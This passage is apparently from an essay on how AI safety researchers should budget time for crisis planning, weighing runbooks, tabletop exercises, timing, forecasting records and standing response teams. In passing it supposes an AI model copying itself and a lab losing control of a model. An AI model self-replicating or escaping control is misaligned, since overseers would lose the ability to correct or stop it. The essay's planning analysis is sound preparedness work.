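The known effects of exercises and scenarios are too different to rank usefully per hour spent. A tabletop exercise gives a few people practice, while a published scenario gives many people something to think about. If the researcher wants her ten colleagues to find the gaps in their runbook, she can adapt RAND's published outline and spend about 30 hours on an exercise, whereas writing her own book-length scenario would be a poor way to find those gaps.

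### Fifteen dollars of avoided damage

People who favour preparation often cite natural disasters, where the record of costs and losses is much better. The best-known estimate, from Healy and Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), is that $1 of US spending on disaster preparedness prevents about $15 of damage.

They combined election results, federal spending and disaster losses for American counties over five presidential election cycles, from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, which helps people after a disaster, from preparedness, such as flood control, fire training and planning for earthquakes. Then they tested whether more preparedness spending in a county over two election cycles led to less damage to property and crops in the next. In simplified form, the calculation is:

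ln(damage) = county effect + year effect + β × ln(earlier preparedness spending) + other factors

Damage and spending are measured per person, with $1 added because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The county effect removes lasting differences between counties, such as one lying on a flood plain, and the year effect removes whatever affects the whole country at once. β is the percentage change in damage that goes with a 1% rise in preparedness spending.

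The first estimate of β was −0.134, so 1% more preparedness spending went with about 0.13% less damage. When Healy and Malhotra also accounted for past damage and relief, β was −0.106. That small reduction can still be worth a lot, because disasters caused an average of $16.5 billion of damage a year, while the government spent only $195 million a year on preparedness. They estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness saved, on average, more than $7 within a single election cycle and about $15 over all later years.

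The researcher would be wrong to apply that ratio to her organisation's runbook and conclude that 350 hours of planning would save 5,250 hours of work. The federal money paid for flood works, equipment and training as well as plans. Floods return to the same places, so engineers know roughly where to build, and Healy and Malhotra had more than 9,000 observations. Nobody has a comparable record of AI crises. Money also buys concrete more easily than skilled people's time. Finally, $15 is the return on an average dollar, but the researcher needs to know the return on her next hour.

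Healy and Malhotra also included a separate term for preparedness spending meant to make disaster response more effective. Its coefficient was −0.030, with a standard error of 0.075, so they found no clear evidence that this spending itself reduced damage. This result is closer to her problem because a runbook is more like this kind of spending than like a flood wall. But it is only weak evidence against runbooks, since a faster response can save lives without reducing the bill for ruined houses.

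Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for preparedness, and the government spent about 16 times as much on relief. One likely reason is that nobody can see the damage that preparation prevented. The finding probably applies beyond voters, since managers and donors in AI safety can't see prevented damage either. They may therefore support too little planning even when it is a good investment. That is a reason for them to look at planning more carefully, but it doesn't establish how many hours to give it.

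### When more imagination means worse judgement

An exercise can also mislead the people who take part. Consultants sell scenario planning partly as a cure for overconfidence. They ask clients to imagine a wider range of futures and to write a full story of how each one would come about. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tried this on political experts, as Bryan Caplan describes in a summary for Econlib (2006). Tetlock compared the probabilities the experts gave before and after they considered ways Canada might break up and ways Japan's economy might develop.

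Invented numbers can show how they gave too much probability to too many outcomes. Suppose an expert gives Canada an 80% chance of staying together and a 20% chance of breaking up. She then writes detailed stories about four routes to a break-up. Each now seems plausible, so she gives each one 12%, or 48% in total, but she lowers the chance of Canada staying together only to 75%. Her probabilities now add up to 123%, although only one of these outcomes can happen.

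In the researcher's formula, this error would raise p, the chance of the crisis. Suppose u is 0.25, G is 5,000 hours and the runbook takes 350 hours. With p at 0.3, the runbook's net value is 25 hours. If the team holds a vivid exercise first and then puts p at 0.45, the net value rises to about 210 hours, even though nobody has learned anything about how likely the crisis is. The same concern applies to the 5% to 20% chance that Plan A gives its own scenario after a year of work on it.

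The team can easily reduce this problem by writing down p before the exercise, listing the alternatives and checking that the probabilities add up to 100%. They can also leave the estimate to someone who didn't take part. Tetlock's result is a strong reason not to use scenarios as forecasts, but it provides little evidence about whether rehearsing a phone call helps people make it faster.

Short training can improve judgement too. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports on four years of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Forecasters who had less than an hour of training in how to avoid common errors were 6% to 11% more accurate than an untrained control group, as measured by Brier scores, which are based on the squared gap between a forecast and what happened. The comparison with a control group is much stronger evidence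 than praise from participants would be.

### The missing comparison

Nobody appears to have tested AI crisis planning by giving similar teams the same crisis, with a plan for only some of them, and comparing the results. RAND has watched many groups face a simulated crisis without a plan, and OpenAI's staff have faced a real one with a plan that didn't fit.

Other fields have worked out parts of the method. For *Enhancing Public Health Preparedness*, Shugarman, Eiseman and colleagues (2005) had experts score 37 public health exercises against set criteria, and the scores varied substantially. Experts can therefore tell exercises apart, though a well-designed exercise doesn't guarantee a good response to an epidemic.

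A first study in AI safety could recruit 20 organisations and choose ten at random to spend 40 hours each on a runbook, while the other ten spent those hours on their usual work. A month later, five people from each organisation would face a surprise two-hour crisis exercise. Judges who didn't know which teams had planned would score how quickly they reached the right people and how good their decisions were. The study would take 400 hours of planning, 200 hours of play and perhaps 300 hours of organising. The total of 900 hours is about a ninth of the time that *AI 2040* seems to have taken.

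The judges should also assess what the second group produced in its 40 hours. Otherwise the study would estimate how much a runbook helps in a crisis but not what the teams gave up to write it.

With only ten teams on each side, the study could reliably detect only a very large difference, of about 1.3 standard deviations. RAND plans to let players in future runs try some of the capabilities that earlier groups asked for, and to have them criticise ready-made playbooks. If it gave a playbook to a random half of 200 groups, it could detect a much smaller difference, of about 0.4 standard deviations, without taking more of the players' time. A two-hour game would still leave out much of what goes wrong in practice, such as a decision-maker who can't be reached on a Sunday.

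## When to plan, and who should do it

A runbook could do well in such a trial and still be a poor use of the researcher's hours. She might have written it years too early, or a colleague whose other work was less important might have been able to write it instead.

### Early work and late work

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Toby Ord considers which kinds of work on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin) people should do early and which they should leave for later. He imagines someone who spends a decade on ways to make self-improving AI safer. She may learn afterwards that AI wasn't the largest risk, that she chose the wrong part of the problem, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway. The difficulty of foreseeing such things is a reason to wait.

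Ord sets four reasons for starting early against it:

- **Course setting** means finding out that an effort is going in the wrong direction and changing it. An early correction improves all the work that follows.
- **Self-improvement** is a lasting gain in ability that needs little upkeep, such as a degree, political influence or a better-run organisation.
- **Growth** is work that leads to more work later. Ord thinks an hour of early movement building could well produce a hundred hours of later labour.
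- **Serial depth** is the number of stages that have to follow one another, like the storeys of a skyscraper.

He is least sure about serial depth, which resembles Cotra's test of lead time, because the business examples he knows of cover a couple of years at most.

Ord finds it quite plausible that specific research done too early is worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that early growth or course setting is worth ten times as much. He doesn't derive either figure, so the figures only indicate how much he thinks timing can matter.

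Some planning is better done now, and some is better left until later. A detailed scenario suffers badly from nearsightedness, because its writer has to guess which company will lead, who will hold office and how the model will fail. But when the researcher worked through her checklist, she found that she knew nobody on the Senate committee's staff, and this changed how she would spend the next few months. That kind of planning is course setting, which helps her more the sooner she does it. Getting to know the staff is self-improvement in Ord's sense, though it takes more upkeep than a degree because congressional aides change jobs.

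Ord concluded that people should spend more of the next decade on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave most research on specific risks for later. He made an exception for early research that helps a field choose its direction or win academic respect. His advice relied on a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, while the median date among the most prominent researchers was 2050. He therefore thought most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. Twelve of those years have passed, and many people in the field now expect such AI within a few years. If they are right, Ord's reasoning implies that people should now do the research on specific risks.

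### One year, three years or ten

The earlier example assumed that the researcher's 40-hour runbook loses a fifth of its remaining usefulness every six months, and that five hours of work restores it. The table applies those figures to a crisis at three possible points in the future. Its last column shows the growth of a resource that increases by 20% a year, such as a community of people working on the problem. Forethought puts the past growth of effective altruism at 10% to 25% a year.

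| Time until the crisis | Usefulness left if she never updates the runbook | Hours needed to keep it up to date | Size of a resource that starts at 1 and grows 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 64% | 10 | 1.2 |
| 3 years | 26% | 30 | 1.7 |
| 10 years | 1% | 100 | 6.2 |

If the crisis is a year away, she should write the details now, and a two-year training programme for newcomers will finish too late to help. If it is ten years away, updating the runbook would take her longer than writing it twice, and recruiting one capable person is probably a better use of the week. If it is three years away, she might start on the contacts and the legal text of her bill, which take time to get right, and leave the rest of the runbook for later.

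Forethought's note on AI timelines gives another reason some plans are worth more if the crisis comes soon. People in AI safety have close links with the leading companies today, and would probably lose influence if governments took over the main projects or China moved ahead. A runbook that depends on a friend inside an AI company may therefore be useless by 2035. Forethought also suggests that funders should mostly focus on AI arriving around 2035, because it takes time to spend large sums well. A funder and an experienced researcher could therefore prepare for different years even if they agreed on every probability.

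In *Slowing AI*, Zach Stein-Perlman considers what will be different shortly before companies deploy the critical models. He expects stronger AI to help with safety research, and people to have a better idea of what dangerous models look like. Governments will probably be trying to act, the field will be more crowded, and the world may change much faster. A researcher therefore has reason to leave technical details until later, when dangerous models are better understood, but to meet Senate aides early, before many other people are trying to reach them.

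Stein-Perlman also thinks that slowing AI now mostly doesn't make it harder to slow AI later, because a policy that works now makes similar policies more likely later. The exception is a leading company's head start over its competitors, which the company can't use again once it has used it up on an early pause. A company that plans to pause near the end has to protect its lead until then.

### What the forecasts missed

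The researcher can't know which row of the table she is in, but she can check how well people have predicted the speed of AI progress so far. Todd (2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*) compares forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and finds that most people expected too little. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, and the general public were the most wrong. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected within six months tended to take six to 18.

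Todd includes his own mistakes. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI reached 94% in September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7%.

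These errors are a reason to plan sooner. Suppose the ten-person team in the earlier example will write its runbook either this year or next. Waiting saves two updates, or 100 hours, but leaves the team without a runbook for a year. With u at 0.25 and G at 5,000 hours, the expected loss is 1,250 hours multiplied by the chance of the crisis in that year. The saving equals the expected loss when that chance is 8%. A team that estimates it at 5% will wait, which is a mistake if faster progress has raised the true chance to 10%.

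The same errors are a reason not to trust a plan's details. Events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts Todd examined. Although its overall pace was too fast, its revenue figure was far too low. It has the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

Forecasts over shorter periods have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares predictions for the end of 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where AI beat the median forecast by 20 percentage points. The most serious incident of 2026 also began with a test of hacking skill. This forecasting record suggests that the researcher can plan in some detail for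 the next year, but should allow for AI to get better at hacking faster than she expects.

She could also overcorrect. Todd made many of his forecasts when it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and he says he had fixed two of his main mistakes by the end of 2025. His prediction that leading AI companies would have $225 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026 may turn out too high. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. A runbook for mass unemployment would have been premature, even though the models arrived sooner than forecast.

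### If crunch time has begun

Stein-Perlman's list of what is different near the end also works as a rough test of whether the end is near. Several items fit late 2026. Claude agents have outperformed people on a safety research problem, OpenAI has paused some of its training, and the US government has forced a company to take models offline. More than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies have signed a statement calling for an international effort to develop ways to manage the speed of AI development (included in the reading list in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*).

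Other items fit less well. Stein-Perlman expects people to see their situation more clearly near the end, but people still disagree about which crisis to prepare for. Outsiders also can't see the strongest systems. The 2 December 2026 podcast episode of the Council on Foreign Relations' *Mind the Gaps* describes a widening gap between the models inside the leading companies and those the public can use. Much of the list would also look the same five years before the end as five months before, so a good match is only moderate evidence that crunch time has begun.

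If the crisis has already begun, planning and direct work start to overlap. The researcher would call the committee's staff this week, send them her bill and offer them an engineer, rather than waiting until a lab loses control of a model. She would also send the committee a two-page memo of her paper's main findings before finishing the rest. At an AI company, a rule about who can stop a suspicious test is both a plan and a safety measure from the day staff adopt it.

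Some planning would remain separate. Someone could steal a model's weights during crunch time, and a team busy with other decisions would still want a page of instructions for responding to the theft.

It also makes sense for the researcher to start with the steps that would be useful even if crunch time is still five years away, because that limits the damage if she is wrong. She loses little by sending a bill early, but she could lose a lot if she stops supervising a junior colleague who would have been an expert by then, or tells officials that the decisive month has come when it hasn't.

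### Whose hours to use

So far the researcher has assumed that she would write the runbook herself. That choice should depend on comparative advantage. A person has a comparative advantage in a task if they would give up less other work to do it than someone else would, even if the other person could do it faster.

Suppose the researcher is her organisation's policy specialist and has a colleague who does alignment research. In an hour, he can produce six units of direct work or three units of planning, while she can produce two units of either. A runbook takes 40 units of planning.

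| Who writes the runbook | Hours it takes | Direct work given up |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment researcher | 13 | 80 units |
| Policy specialist | 20 | 40 units |

He would finish sooner, but the organisation would give up twice as much direct work. She should write the runbook and ask him only for what she can't supply, such as which signs would show that a model had copied itself. If that takes him two hours, the organisation loses 12 units of his direct work, which is a reasonable trade for avoiding a serious technical mistake.

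The answer can change from week to week. If Congress is drafting an AI bill, an hour of her direct work might be worth ten units instead of two. Writing the runbook that week would mean giving up 200 units, so even the alignment researcher would be a better choice to write it. Waiting until the bill is finished would be better still, unless the crisis looks close. Ord applies the same idea over decades and wants people to do each kind of labour when it has a comparative advantage.

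Organisations differ in the same way. Only the researcher's own team can decide who speaks for it, and an outsider would take far longer to learn who its members know. Every organisation therefore has to do those first few hours of planning itself. But the analysis of what a hacking wave or a stolen model would involve is much the same for all of them, so a group that specialises in it could save the others a lot of time.

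### A shared scenario group

Marie Davidsen Buhl of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has proposed a group to identify the changes that could matter most over about five years, work out how AI safety organisations should respond, and compare that with what they would actually do. Her examples of such changes include a US–China war, a government takeover of AI development, and strong evidence that human-level AI is less than a year away. If the same gap appeared in several scenarios, the group would recommend ways to fill it now.

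Buhl suspects that too little of this work gets done because it is a public good. Everyone benefits from a good analysis, so no single organisation has enough reason to pay for it. She suggests that two people could start by spending a month on one scenario, which would cost about $16,000 in salaries. They would work roughly 300 hours between them, a little less than the 350 that one organisation's runbook took in the earlier example. If 50 organisations each saved ten hours by using the analysis, they would save 500 hours in total.

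But the people who could run the group well might do more good in direct governance work. Buhl also warns that exercises take a lot of time to create and to play, and that many of the players would be people in important roles. If 20 senior people each spent an eight-hour day on an exercise, that would take 160 hours. If each of their hours is worth five ordinary hours, the exercise would displace the equivalent of 800 ordinary hours of other work. Written analysis would avoid most of that, though leaders may be less likely to use analysis they took no part in.

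Buhl also considered a group that would write crisis playbooks, but preferred scenario analysis. She argues that it is hard to predict a crisis and the right actions far enough in advance, and hard to persuade the people who matter to use somebody else's plan. This judgement favours course setting over runbooks, and it comes from someone who wants more preparation. But she spent about 20 hours on the proposal, was only moderately excited about it, and had no background in AI strategy or crisis management.

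### Teams on standby

A standing response team would supply people as well as advice. *Case for emergency response teams* (technicalities and Kulveit, 2022) proposed one called ALERT, short for Active Long-termist Emergency Response Team. Kulveit and Arb Research founder Gavin Leech (forum name technicalities) had worked on a research and policy effort during the Covid-19 pandemic. They found that it often lacked project managers and would have done much better if its members had trained together beforehand.

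One proposal is for a reserve of 30 to 50 people who keep ordinary jobs, since good people would be reluctant to sit idle until a disaster came. Each reservist would be at least 90% likely to be able to switch to emergency work on two days' notice. They would train together for 7 to 14 days a year. For 40 people training for ten eight-hour days, the training alone would take 3,200 hours a year, or almost two people's full-time work.

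By October 2022 ALERT had seed funding, a board and 50 candidate reservists, but no director, and it never launched. Rethink Priorities reports that ALERT's money went to Dendritic, a project on biological catastrophes. In 2024 Leech wrote that ALERT never grew beyond five people and a list of contacts, and that the main obstacle was having to find a director and funding at the same time. ALERT's advertisement had described the director's job as fully funded, so the money it lacked was presumably for other expenses.

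Sentinel, founded by the forecaster Nuño Sempere and the software entrepreneur Rai Sur, got further by starting small. It combined a team to watch for signs of catastrophe with a reserve team to act on them. Sempere and Sur (2024) report in *Sentinel Funding Memo* that it received grants of $10,000 in March 2024 and $85,000 that July. By August it had four forecasters and a response team of about ten, including Leech. Sempere and Sur argued for small teams mainly by citing VaccinateCA, a volunteer group that tracked where Americans could get Covid-19 vaccines more successfully than the government did. The example shows that such a team can succeed, but not how often, because volunteer groups that achieve nothing are rarely written about.

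By November 2025 Sentinel was spending about $300,000 a year. Its weekly brief had 3,936 subscribers, and its forecasters had produced a rapid analysis of Israel's strike on Iran. But according to rai and Sempere (2025), in *Sentinel*, it had given emergency response a lower priority that year because money was short. They wanted funding for these items:

| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| Head of emergency response, for a year | $150,000 |
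| Alert system for volunteers, including its first year of operation | $130,000 |
| Cash to spend within 24 hours of an emergency | $100,000 |
| Three drills | $45,000 |

The total of $425,000 is more than Sentinel's budget at the time. By mid-2026 Sentinel called its response team "somewhat inactive". Its forecasting continued, and Sempere's *US seizes Iranian cargo ship, Iran-US peace talks uncertain, cyberattack estimates* (2026) was the sixteenth weekly brief of that year.

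In both projects, the response team was the part that didn't last. One likely reason is that forecasters give donors something to read every week, while a response team has little to show them after a year without a crisis. Sentinel's founders estimate that, with full funding, it would reduce existential risk by 0.035 percentage points (range 0.004 to 0.11). This is weak evidence because the founders are raising money, and they admit that the estimate may be too optimistic.

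An existing organisation can also change direction when a crisis comes. In a comment on the ALERT proposal, Peter Wildeford of Rethink Priorities said that his organisation moved five researchers to full-time Covid-19 work in March 2020. They found no practical opportunities better than their normal work, so only one continued with Covid-19, for another six months. The switch required no standing team, and its result is a reason not to assume that an hour in a crisis is always worth ten ordinary ones. Another commenter, Haydn Belfield, said that informal networks of people who trust each other had quickly formed groups to respond to proposed AI rules in the European Union and the United States. For an organisation of ten people, building a few such relationships is probably a better use of resources than a share in a reserve team.

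### Governments

Governments can do things that none of these groups can, such as order a company to shut down a model, share intelligence with allies and pay for a permanent staff. But they don't appear to be well prepared. In 2026 the United Nations surveyed 1,300 people in 155 countries about 28 global risks. Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) reports that AI and other frontier technologies ranked 24th for how ready international institutions are to deal with them, and a breakdown of cybersecurity ranked 26th. The survey measured opinions about international bodies, so a particular country could be much better prepared than the ranking suggests.

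Buhl considered a version of her scenario group that would urge governments to plan for AI crises. She was excited about it, but thought that governments might not yet have enough influence over such a crisis to write good procedures, and that campaigning for plans could distract officials from more urgent requests. Her doubt about their influence became less convincing when the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models offline in June 2026, but her concern about distraction still applies. If the researcher gets one half-hour meeting with a Senate aide, she may have to choose between asking for a crisis plan and asking for inspections of large training runs.

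Inspections are probably the better request. Officials can't write a useful plan for models whose abilities they don't know, and the companies that now have the strongest models don't have to show them to outsiders. Inspections would let officials learn what those models can do, and her unfinished paper explains how to inspect them.
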